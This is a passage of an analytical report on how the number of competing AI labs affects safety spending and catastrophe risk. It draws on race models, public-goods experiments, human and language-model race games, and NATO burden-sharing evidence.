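The teams in that model have no budgets, so it cannot distinguish adding a lab that brings new money from dividing the existing money among more labs. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of "doom" if AGI arrives.

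A much simpler example shows why. Suppose n labs share 300 units equally and can spend them on speed or safety. A lab's chance of arriving first is its share of all spending on speed. The winner's AI is safe with probability y/300, where y is what the winner spent on safety. The prize is worth 100, and every lab loses 10 in a disaster, whether or not it raced.

| Labs | Each spends on speed | Each spends on safety | Chance of disaster | Expected value to each lab |
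|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 0% | 100 |
| 2 | 46.9 | 103.1 | 66% | 10.6 |
| 3 | 37.7 | 62.3 | 79% | −1.0 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 34.7 | 88% | −6.5 |

A lone lab cannot lose the race, so it has no reason to spend on speed. When there are rivals, each lab spends on speed to try to win the prize, and total spending on speed rises from 94 with two labs to 126 with five. The winner also relies on a smaller safety budget. Three labs spend a total of 187 on safety, but only 62 of it benefits the winner's AI. If the labs shared their safety results, more of that spending would benefit the winner's AI, but each lab would also have a reason to spend less.

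New money doesn't prevent this. If each lab instead brings its own 100, a single lab spends all of it on safety, two labs spend 69 each, and five labs spend 58 each. In the BBV model, by contrast, entry raises total research a little.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also identify a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. In the example, the critical size lies between two and three labs. With three, each lab expects to lose 1.0 by racing, but a lab that dropped out while the other two carried on would expect to lose 7.9, since it would face the same danger with no chance of the prize. Dziuda makes this argument in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

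Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner in their model, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical size. According to the UChicago Harris article, extra resources are more likely to make development safer when there are few firms. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. (The small example has no such reversal, because extra money there always buys some safety.)

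### How much delay a racing lab will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race between labs that each have their own computing power. The race covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed five percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

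Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, might strike. It rises as models become more capable and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure at each level. Gan's "value of a month", V, is the net amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes. Racing labs stop speeding up when

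V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the rate at which a lab discounts later profits (0.25% a month). The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5. The last term, π, is the part of the labs' combined stake that depends on who wins. The rest is value that each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe.

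The formula takes three steps:

1. Each lab causes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a lab that arrives a month sooner adds only V/N to the danger it faces.
2. The lab gains r from earlier profits. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from a better chance at the prize, which it takes entirely from its rivals.
3. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition above.

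With three labs and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing lab would therefore refuse a month's delay that removed 5% of hazard. If the industry set one speed for all three labs, it would accept a month's delay that removed more than 0.25% of hazard, because a common speed doesn't change who wins.

### Two, three, four and five labs

Adding a lab raises this hurdle because each lab then bears a smaller fraction of the hazard it causes and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize is a smaller part of the total stake when more labs have something else to lose, but this reduction is too small to reverse the effect.

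| Labs | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, common speed | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Four and five labs get the same result because 95% is all that remains after safety research.

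These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, so the three-lab row is an input and only the other rows are results. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the three-lab hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs settle on a 50% share for capability.

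The table also assumes that a new lab brings no danger of its own. Three labs at a given speed create the same total hazard as one. Gan relaxes this by fixing the hazard of each lab at a third of the industry's original total. A lab then bears the same fraction of its own hazard however many rivals it has, and the condition becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The hurdle is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% again with five. Each lab may therefore race a little less hard as the number of labs grows beyond three. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises as the number grows from one to five, because every new lab adds a source of danger.

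### Safety research that labs race away

In Gan's model, serving customers brings a lab nothing, so a lab free to choose would move all the computing power it uses for customers into safety. Gan therefore had to hold safety effort fixed, and his results cannot show whether labs cut safety research as their number grows. The extra risk in his model comes only from speed.

He does vary the safety effort imposed on the labs. If every lab must spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, three racing labs raise their capability spending from 50% to 75%, the new maximum, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If the labs also kept to a common speed, it would fall to 4%.

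He also varies how much safety knowledge each month of research produces, which is close to what a published alignment breakthrough would do for everyone. If research became a quarter more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs speed up, spending 61% on capability instead of 50%, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Labs in this model respond to better alignment research by racing faster, whereas a lab in the BBV model responds to others' research by funding less of its own. Shared research can therefore lose part of its benefit even if no lab cuts its contribution.

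### When one lab holds back

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the slow common speed on its own, its two rivals reduce capability spending only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar share. A lab that cuts its capability spending to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

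In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value a lab keeps without winning, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise, they speed up. Two labs always meet this condition, but three need a prize of more than 3 times that value, four need more than 8 times and five need more than 15 times. The UChicago Harris article is more optimistic, arguing that competitors should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, that response becomes harder to count on as the number of labs grows.

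Publishing capability research removes the incentive to race in this model if every lab publishes everything immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's work moves a shared frontier, so the condition becomes V = r, as under a common speed. A publication delay brings back part of the head start, and foreign rivals can read the papers too. Sharing alignment results, by contrast, gives each lab less reason to pay for more alignment research.

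### When safety itself wins customers

Tsoy's market has one model provider and several competing customer firms, but no race for a prize. A customer firm such as a travel agency would lose money if its booking chatbot gave bad legal advice, so a safer chatbot would help it take sales from rivals.

The provider's safety training helps all its customers, and the provider can charge each of them for part of the benefit, so it invests more as the number of customer firms grows. Each firm invests less, because it has fewer sales to protect when there are more competitors and because the provider has already done some of the work. As long as the firms are still investing, they cut back by exactly as much as the provider's training is worth to them, so the provider adds nothing to the total. When there are few firms, the total therefore falls as more enter. Once the provider does more than any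 firm would want for itself, the firms stop investing, and the total rises with each new customer.

In both Tsoy's model and Gan's, firms compete to take business from their rivals. The advantage goes to the lab that arrives first in Gan's model and to the firm with fewer accidents in Tsoy's. Which model is closer to frontier AI depends on the kind of failure. Tsoy's fits faults that customers notice, but it leaves out catastrophic risks. The firms he counts are all customers of a single lab, so we can learn little from his result about what happens when another frontier lab enters.

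### Waiting for a rival to go first

Labs can also free-ride on what others learn by releasing a model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and waiting one period. A firm that releases now wins a larger share of the market and learns whether its system is safe, and it can withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which gives only a rough indication of whether its system is safe. Because AI companies build on similar methods, the two systems are likely to have similar faults, so each firm also learns from the other's release.

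Suppose that a firm loses 2 on average by releasing early, but the release shows whether the technology is safe, which is worth 5 to each firm. A firm that releases alone gains 3 while the other gains 5, so each would prefer the other to go first. If the reward for being early is larger, both may rush to release a system that neither would release if they decided together.

Choi and his co-authors find that firms release too early when the technology is fairly unlikely to be unsafe. At higher probabilities they can release too late, because each waits for the other's experiment. When the probability is high enough, neither releases, which also maximises their joint profit. Greater similarity between the systems makes a premature release more likely, because both are then more likely to turn out safe, in which case a firm that waited would have lost market share. Labs that adopt the same published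 alignment method might make their systems' faults more alike, though the paper does not study that case.

### Keeping a slower pace without a rule

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms observe each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest could be the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

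A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Suppose two firms are equally capable and both are at the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, which advances at rate g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no hazard. Both are therefore better off keeping pace when the hazard from racing exceeds the extra growth it brings, (1 − g)(α − β).

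Against a rival that races regardless, the calculation is different. The firm gives up (1 − g)α by slowing down, as the rival's progress cuts its profits either way. It therefore slows down only if the hazard exceeds this larger amount. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms that are level at the threshold cannot settle on pacing together forever. Above 1, racing forever is not an equilibrium. In between, both patterns are equilibria, and the firms may get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. (If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.)

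Faster safety progress makes pacing possible at a much smaller hazard, since the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9. This is more encouraging than Gan's result, in which labs offset part of any improvement in safety research by going faster. But neither model includes labs paying for research that advances everyone's safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm can change how fast the threshold moves, so they leave open who would fund such research.

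Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose firms see each other's progress only when a rival releases a model, some time after building it. A firm that breaks a tacit agreement to pace can use this delay to build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, but at high enough hazards it survives any delay.

A greater danger does not always encourage restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy AGI in which a larger shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss. That paper varies how bad the catastrophe would be, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how quickly it tends to arrive. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it cannot show whether pacing survives among more labs. Pacing seems likely to become harder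 with each additional lab, because the others have to watch it and it could start the race.

### What a new lab changes in each model

| Model | What a new lab adds | What the labs share | Effect on safety effort or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | One more team, with no budget | The disaster | Each team takes less care, and risk rises |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No resources, since a fixed pool is divided further | The disaster | A larger share goes to speed, and risk rises |
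| Gan, industry hazard held constant | Its own computing power, but no extra danger | The hazard, split equally | Safety effort is fixed, labs go faster, and risk rises from 53% to 81% |
| Gan, hazard fixed per lab | Its own computing power and its own danger | The sum of all labs' hazards | Safety effort is fixed, each lab may slow down beyond three, and total risk still rises |
| Tsoy | A customer firm that uses the provider's model | The provider's safety training | The provider invests more and each firm less, so the total falls and then rises (no catastrophic risk) |
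| Choi and colleagues | Nothing, since there are always two firms | What an early release reveals about safety | Competition can make releases too early or too late |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nothing, since there are always two firms | The disaster and the safety threshold | The firms race at low hazard, pace at high hazard, and may do either in between |

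## Laboratory experiments on group size and unequal budgets

In the BBV model and the race models, each lab works out its best reply to the others and acts on it. Since the late 1970s, economists have given people simple versions of the free-rider problem, paid them according to their choices and compared the results with the theory. The players, mostly students, usually contribute more than the theory predicts.

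### The standard experiment

Four people each get 50 tokens, which they privately divide between two accounts. A token in the private account pays its owner 1 cent. A token in the group account pays 0.3 cents to each of the four, whoever put it there. The marginal per-capita return (MPCR) is therefore 0.3. It is what each member earns from one more token in the group account, divided by what that token would earn its owner in the private account. The table shows a player's earnings in cents if everyone puts in either all 50 tokens or none.

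| Others who contribute | You contribute nothing | You contribute everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 15 |
| 1 | 65 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 45 |
| 3 | 95 | 60 |

Contributing costs you 35 cents whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about her own earnings keeps all her tokens. If all four do this, each earns 50, but each would earn 60 if they all contributed. The earlier example of two labs that each gained 0.7 from a unit of research was the same game with two players and an MPCR of 0.7.

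The group does best when everyone contributes all their tokens, so the percentage of tokens contributed is also the percentage of the efficient level that the group reaches. The game therefore directly tests Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of that level. Self-interested players are predicted to contribute nothing at any group size as long as the MPCR is below 1, so any effect of size must come from something this prediction leaves out.

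Suppose the group grows from four people to forty. If the MPCR stays at 0.3, each token in the group account is worth 12 cents to the group instead of 1.2. If each token is still worth 1.2 cents to the group, the MPCR falls to 0.03. The constant MPCR corresponds to the undivided benefit in the discussion of Olson, and the diluted MPCR to the divided one. Each newcomer brings another 50 tokens in both cases, so these experiments test the effect of entry, not fragmentation.

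### Groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the effect of group size from that of the marginal per capita return (MPCR) by using groups of 4 and 10 and MPCRs of 0.30 and 0.75. Larger groups gave less when the MPCR fell as the group grew. When the MPCR stayed the same, group size had no significant effect, and if anything the groups of 10 gave slightly more.

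Because ten people may be too few to behave like a large group, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 new experiments with 1,908 participants in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each experiment had at least ten rounds, and participants saw the group's total after every round. Paying 100 people at once was too expensive, so most participants were students who logged in over several weeks and earned extra course credit, worth at most 3 points on a final average out of 100. Anyone who missed a round was counted as contributing nothing.

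At an MPCR of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. The groups of 100 contributed between 30% and 40% of their tokens at both MPCRs, although the theory predicts zero. This contradicts the claim that larger groups fall further short of the optimum, at least when adding members doesn't reduce the benefit each member gets from a contribution. It also contradicts the claim that larger groups provide less in total, because 100 people giving a third of their tokens provide far more than four people giving the same share. The players all had the same budget and MPCR, so the results cannot show whether the largest member bears a disproportionate share of the cost.

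The experiments also include three pairs of group sizes in which a token has the same total value to the smaller group as to the larger, so the two differ only in dilution.

| Value of one token to the group | Smaller group | Larger group | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 cents | 4 people, MPCR 0.30 | 40 people, MPCR 0.03 | Low in both |
| 3 cents | 4 people, MPCR 0.75 | 10 people, MPCR 0.30 | Higher in the group of 4 |
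| 30 cents | 40 people, MPCR 0.75 | 100 people, MPCR 0.30 | No discernible difference |

Only the middle pair supports Olson, and it supports his claim about the shortfall more clearly than his claim about the total. Ten people have two and a half times as many tokens as four, so their total contribution is lower only if the share they contribute is more than 60% lower. The middle pair is also closest to the number of frontier labs.

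One weakness of the design is that only three groups of 100 played at each MPCR. Another is that between 35% and 45% of the players in those groups missed each of the later rounds, and their tokens automatically went to the private account. If 40% were absent, those who took part must have given between half and two thirds of their tokens. In groups of 4 with the low MPCR, absences in the later rounds reached 60%, so part of the gap between small and large groups comes from differences in attendance.

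To check whether course credit explained the earlier results, Isaac and colleagues ran three 40-person sessions for cash at an MPCR of 0.30. Each session cost more than $900. The players, linked by computer between Indiana and Arizona, gave even more than the students who had played for credit.

### Why a larger group might give more

A contributor loses money on every token, but she can come out ahead if her example leads others to give enough. At an MPCR of 0.30, she loses 0.7 cents on each token she contributes and gets back 0.3 cents for each token someone else adds, so she breaks even if the others add 2.33 tokens in total for each of hers. That is 0.78 tokens from each of the others in a group of 4, and 0.02 in a group of 100. Isaac and colleagues suggest that people contribute partly as a signal, and do so more readily when a small response from each of the others would repay them.

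This explains why groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.03 gave so little. Each of the other 39 members would have to add 0.83 tokens to repay one contributed token, about as many as in a group of 4 at 0.30, and the two kinds of group behaved alike. But it doesn't explain why groups of 40 and 100 gave no more at 0.75 than at 0.30, although sending a signal loses the contributor less money at 0.75. It also cannot explain why people still contribute in the last round, when they can no longer influence anyone. Isaac and colleagues mention fairness and the satisfaction of giving as possible reasons.

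Nine labs with an MPCR of 0.30 would be in between. For one lab to break even on each unit it contributed, each of the other eight would have to contribute 0.29 units.

Later experiments used groups of 60 and 100 people and marginal per capita returns (MPCRs) of 0.02 and 0.04. These groups can provide a public good about as well as small groups whose members get back much more from each contribution, although small changes in the MPCR have a strong effect. Olson's claim that very large groups are unlikely to provide anything does not hold up well in the laboratory.

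Olson expected smaller groups to cooperate more, and at a high MPCR, pairs do cooperate more than groups of three, four or eight. The number of frontier labs, on any reasonable count, is closer to this range than to 40 or 100, so the finding that large groups do as well as small ones is less relevant to AI than it first seems.

### What averages hide

In the groups of 100, 37% to 39% of players gave nothing in the tenth round, while 15% to 20% gave all their tokens. Many others changed their contributions sharply from round to round. A large group's average contribution is fairly predictable because the group includes all of these types. If one person in six gives everything, a random group of four has about an even chance of including no such person.

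Contributions also fall as the game goes on, though more slowly when the players know that it will last longer. In groups of 10 with an MPCR of 0.30, Isaac and colleagues ran two games of 40 rounds and one of 60. The share of tokens contributed fell from 57.5% to 6.8% over 40 rounds, and from 51% to 19.2% over 60. These players had played before, and a handout told them which choices would earn the most for an individual and for the group, so they probably didn't contribute because they misunderstood the rules. Practice alone does not seem to explain the decline either, because contributions would then fall at the same speed in every game.

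AI labs do not know how many rounds they will play. A lab that expects a decisive breakthrough within two years has fewer rounds left in which it could benefit from restraint than one that expects decades of competition.

### Games in which selfish players still contribute something

The standard game cannot test the BBV model well. In that game the model always predicts a contribution of zero, so every mistake looks like generosity, and a player who picks a number at random gives an average of 25 of her 50 tokens. The model also predicts who will contribute and how contributions will change after a transfer, but testing those predictions requires a game where self-interested players contribute something.

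Suppose three players have 20 tokens each, and each earns the number of tokens she keeps multiplied by the total in the group account. In equilibrium each gives 5, for a total of 15, while the efficient level is 10 each. Players can now give more or less than predicted, although a random choice still averages 10.

| Budgets | Predicted contributions | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
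| 23, 20, 17 | 8, 5, 2 | 15 |
| 40, 10, 10 | 20, 0, 0 | 20 |

A small transfer should not change the total contribution, while a large one should raise it and leave the richest player as the only contributor. The experiment in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* confirmed neutrality for group totals but not for individuals, who adjusted too little. In the example, a player who gained 3 tokens might give 2 more instead of 3, and the player who lost them might give 2 less. The total would still be 15, but the richer player would contribute less than predicted and the poorer player more. The group prediction held because the individual errors cancelled out, which is weaker support for the theory than if each player had contributed as predicted.

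A small tax paid into the group account should also be neutral, meaning that voluntary contributions fall by the amount of the tax. When Andreoni tested this prediction in the laboratory, contributions fell by less, so the total rose. This fits his earlier model of charity, in which people also benefit from the act of giving.

The prediction that large inequality raises the total has less support. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues summarize experiments in which players differ in their budgets or in what they gain, in games where every extra token counts. They conclude that such differences can reduce contributions but do not always do so. Some of these experiments use the standard game, where inequality should make no difference to selfish players, so the summary is not a clean test of the BBV model. Still, it gives little reason to expect a dominant lab to raise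 total funding as the model implies.

### Who pays when a project needs a minimum budget

Corazzini and colleagues ran an experiment on projects that fail unless the group raises enough money, much like alignment research with a large start-up cost. Each group of four had 220 tokens in total, and a project needed 132 to succeed. In some groups every player had 55 tokens, and in others the players had 34, 48, 62 and 76. Players could contribute to several projects, and they lost any tokens they gave to a project that fell short.

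This game has many equilibria. In one, nobody gives anything because nobody expects the others to. Any division of the 132 tokens that the players can afford is also an equilibrium, because each player would rather give her share than let the project fail. An equal division would take 33 tokens from each player, leaving the poorest with 1 token and the richest with 43. The groups instead settled on divisions in which richer players paid much more, enough to offset most of the difference in budgets. Leaving everyone with the same amount would have required payments of 12, 26, 40 and 54 tokens.

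This gives some support to Olson's claim that the largest member bears a disproportionate share, since richer players contributed more even when they gained no more from the project. But a self-interested player had no reason to prefer one division to another, as long as the project went ahead. Corazzini and colleagues interpret the pattern as reflecting what people expect of one another, not what they would choose. In earlier single-project experiments of this kind, players with different budgets tended to give similar shares of their budgets, though in one experiment the richer players gave more tokens but a smaller share.

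When the projects benefited players differently, the groups tended to fund the one that the richest player liked best. They did this from the first rounds, even when the richest player was not yet the largest contributor, because each player expected the others to support that project. If alignment research works similarly, the largest lab's influence on which problems get attention could be greater than its share of the funding. The BBV model can't represent this effect because it includes only one kind of research.

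### An AI race with human players

Public-goods experiments don't include a race for a prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 340 people, recruited online, play companies racing in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did.

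A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group.

In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they also tie, and each expects 61 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. At 60% and 90%, both would therefore do better by always choosing Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize, and expects about 99 points even at a maximum risk of 90%.

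After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing results from the other two.

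The clearest pattern, found in later exploratory analysis, was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which firms that can watch each other may keep to a slower pace together or get stuck in a race.

The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind makes people less safe is thinner. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play in the same estimates. Leads also weren't assigned at random. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so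 it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

All the races had two players, so the experiment cannot show how a third company would affect safety. The harm also fell only on the winner, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model an unsafe winner brings disaster on everybody. The experiment therefore did not test their version of the race with human players.

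### Language models in races of three to five companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models and compared their choices with the human data. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its choices did not follow the same patterns. Behaviour varied widely between people but stayed within a narrow range for most of the models.

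Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two smallest OpenAI models. Each model played against copies of itself.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe choices peaked at four companies for both models, but the difference between the models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. Pham and colleagues do not treat the table as a measure of the effect of group size, because they ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies, and the instructions grew longer as they added companies.

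The pay-offs also changed with group size, because the companies divide a fixed benefit of 4 points each round and Safe development costs 1 point. If everyone is Safe, each company earns 0.33 points a round in a group of three but loses 0.2 in a group of five. The benefit is diluted as in Olson's example of a fixed prize, so an increase in Unsafe play could have come from the smaller pay-offs rather than the number of rivals.

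A more basic doubt is whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected pay-offs correctly only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the two models in the table. Telling a model that its company's executive was more or less willing to take risks changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

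GPT-5-nano showed something like the human reaction to falling behind. Without instructions about risk, it chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in the lead. When the prompt described its executive as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than when it was behind (50%). Pham and colleagues think this reversal arises because models that often choose Unsafe are more likely to be in the lead in the first place.

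### From students to companies

Experiments with students are good at isolating causes. An experimenter can add 36 people to a group and change nothing else, whereas a new AI lab brings money, takes customers, hires researchers and changes how other labs see their prospects. The experiments found that group size alone does not make people give less, and that people in small groups give less when they get less back. Both findings are therefore informative about Olson's reasoning, which he applied to groups of people and firms alike.

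The amounts students give are a poor guide to what companies would give. A player who puts half her tokens into the group account might lose a few cents, or a fraction of a point on her course average. The forty people in each cash session earned about $20 apiece, and the bonus in the AI race was at most £5. It is easy to be generous when so little is at stake. An executive who gives away a tenth of a lab's computing power has to explain the decision to investors, and competitors can use what the lab gave away, whereas a player in the public-goods experiments loses nothing when others get richer.

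Some of the differences favour companies. The students in the cash sessions could not talk to one another, whereas AI labs can negotiate, publish their commitments and hire people to check on others. Labs also deal with one another repeatedly under their own names, so one that stops contributing may damage its reputation. Other differences favour the students, who learn the group's exact total after every round and know what a token will earn. A lab has to guess how much its rivals spend on alignment research, and may not find out for years whether the research was useful.

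## Evidence from alliances, Wikipedia and shared software

A government setting a defence budget has far more at stake than a student with 50 tokens in a lab experiment, but researchers can't change the size of an alliance to see what happens. Field studies of shared goods therefore rely on existing groups, such as military alliances, or on groups changed by an outside event, such as the Chinese Wikipedia in 2005.

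### Larger allies, heavier burdens

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is an alliance of North American and European countries that have promised to defend one another. Each country sets its own defence budget. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats the security these budgets buy as a public good, because forces that deter an attack on the alliance protect every member, whoever pays for them.

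In their model, as in the BBV model, free protection from allies works like extra income. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the income of Little Atlantis but is otherwise the same. If it also provides twice as much defence, both countries spend the same fraction of their income on defence. Another unit of defence costs the same in both countries but protects twice as many people in Big Atlantis, so it is worth twice as much there. Big Atlantis therefore wants to buy more, or Little Atlantis less, and Big Atlantis ends up spending the larger fraction.

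Olson and Zeckhauser tested this prediction on 14 NATO allies with figures for 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of an ally's economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. It was 0.64 in a separate set of data for 1960. Holding income per head constant made little difference. These results support Olson's claim that the largest member bears a disproportionate share of the cost. The test does not measure whether the alliance as a whole spent too little. Olson and Zeckhauser based that claim on the model and on NATO's failure to raise as many divisions as its own members had called necessary.

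With only 14 countries, a single country can change the correlation considerably. Without the United States, the 1964 correlation drops to 0.36, which could easily be chance among 13 countries. Without Portugal, it rises to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy in the sample and the second-heaviest burden, 7.7%, and it was fighting an independence movement in Angola at the time. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that war as an example of military spending that has its own purpose but may strengthen the alliance as a by-product.

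The BBV model predicts the right direction, but its amounts are far off. In 1964 Germany, the alliance's second-largest economy, had an income 16% the size of America's. If all the allies had cared equally about the shared defence and got no other benefit from their spending, Germany and everyone smaller would have been far below the contributor threshold, and the United States would have paid for everything. In fact the others paid 29% of the total.

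NATO funded shared depots and pipelines under a different rule from the rest of its budget. The allies negotiated a percentage for each member, which then paid that share of every project. In 1960 the United States had 63% of the allies' combined income and 74% of their military budgets, but it paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. Smaller allies generally contributed larger fractions of their income to infrastructure (rank correlation −0.54).

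Under the percentage rule, an ally that pays a tenth of each project gets ten dollars' worth of pipeline for every dollar it spends, so it will support any project that is worth to it at least a tenth of the total cost. If each member's percentage matches its share of the benefits, all of them want the efficient amount. The five equal labs that funded 10.87 units of research separately would each want a total of 50, the efficient level, if they bound themselves to split the cost of every unit five ways. NATO's case doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe, and the host countries, mostly small ones, earned money from the construction and eventually owned the result.

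### Troops that protect their own country first

The main rival explanation for who pays in NATO is that allies buy defence partly for themselves. Olson and Zeckhauser already allowed for this, noting that countries may keep larger armies because they distrust their allies, so a less united alliance can end up with larger forces.

Economists later used the idea to explain why the 1964 pattern faded. NATO's main protection in its early years was the threat that the United States would answer a Soviet attack on Europe with an all-out nuclear strike. That threat covered Luxembourg as well as Germany, and Luxembourg could add nothing to it. In 1967 NATO adopted a doctrine called flexible response, under which it would respond to an attack in proportion, with conventional troops as well as nuclear weapons. Troops on a border protect the country that stations them there more than they protect a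 distant ally, so a country that wanted this protection had more reason to pay for it.

Sandler and Shimizu review later studies in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*. One found a significant correlation between size and burden from 1960 to 1966, and afterwards only in 1973. Another found none between 1967 and 1992, and a third found none between 1988 and 1999. Sandler and Shimizu's own yearly correlations for 1999 to 2010 range from −0.02 to 0.27, and none is significant. The timing fits the private-benefit explanation, but not perfectly, since an early study found that the correlation was already weakening after 1961.

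A more direct test is to look at how an ally responds when the others spend more. In the BBV model, it cuts its own budget. Murdoch and Sandler, whose 1984 study is part of the review, related each ally's spending to the other allies' earlier spending. They found that the relationship became more positive after flexible response took hold, as one would expect if the allies' forces had become complements, so that one country's tanks were more useful when its neighbours had tanks too.

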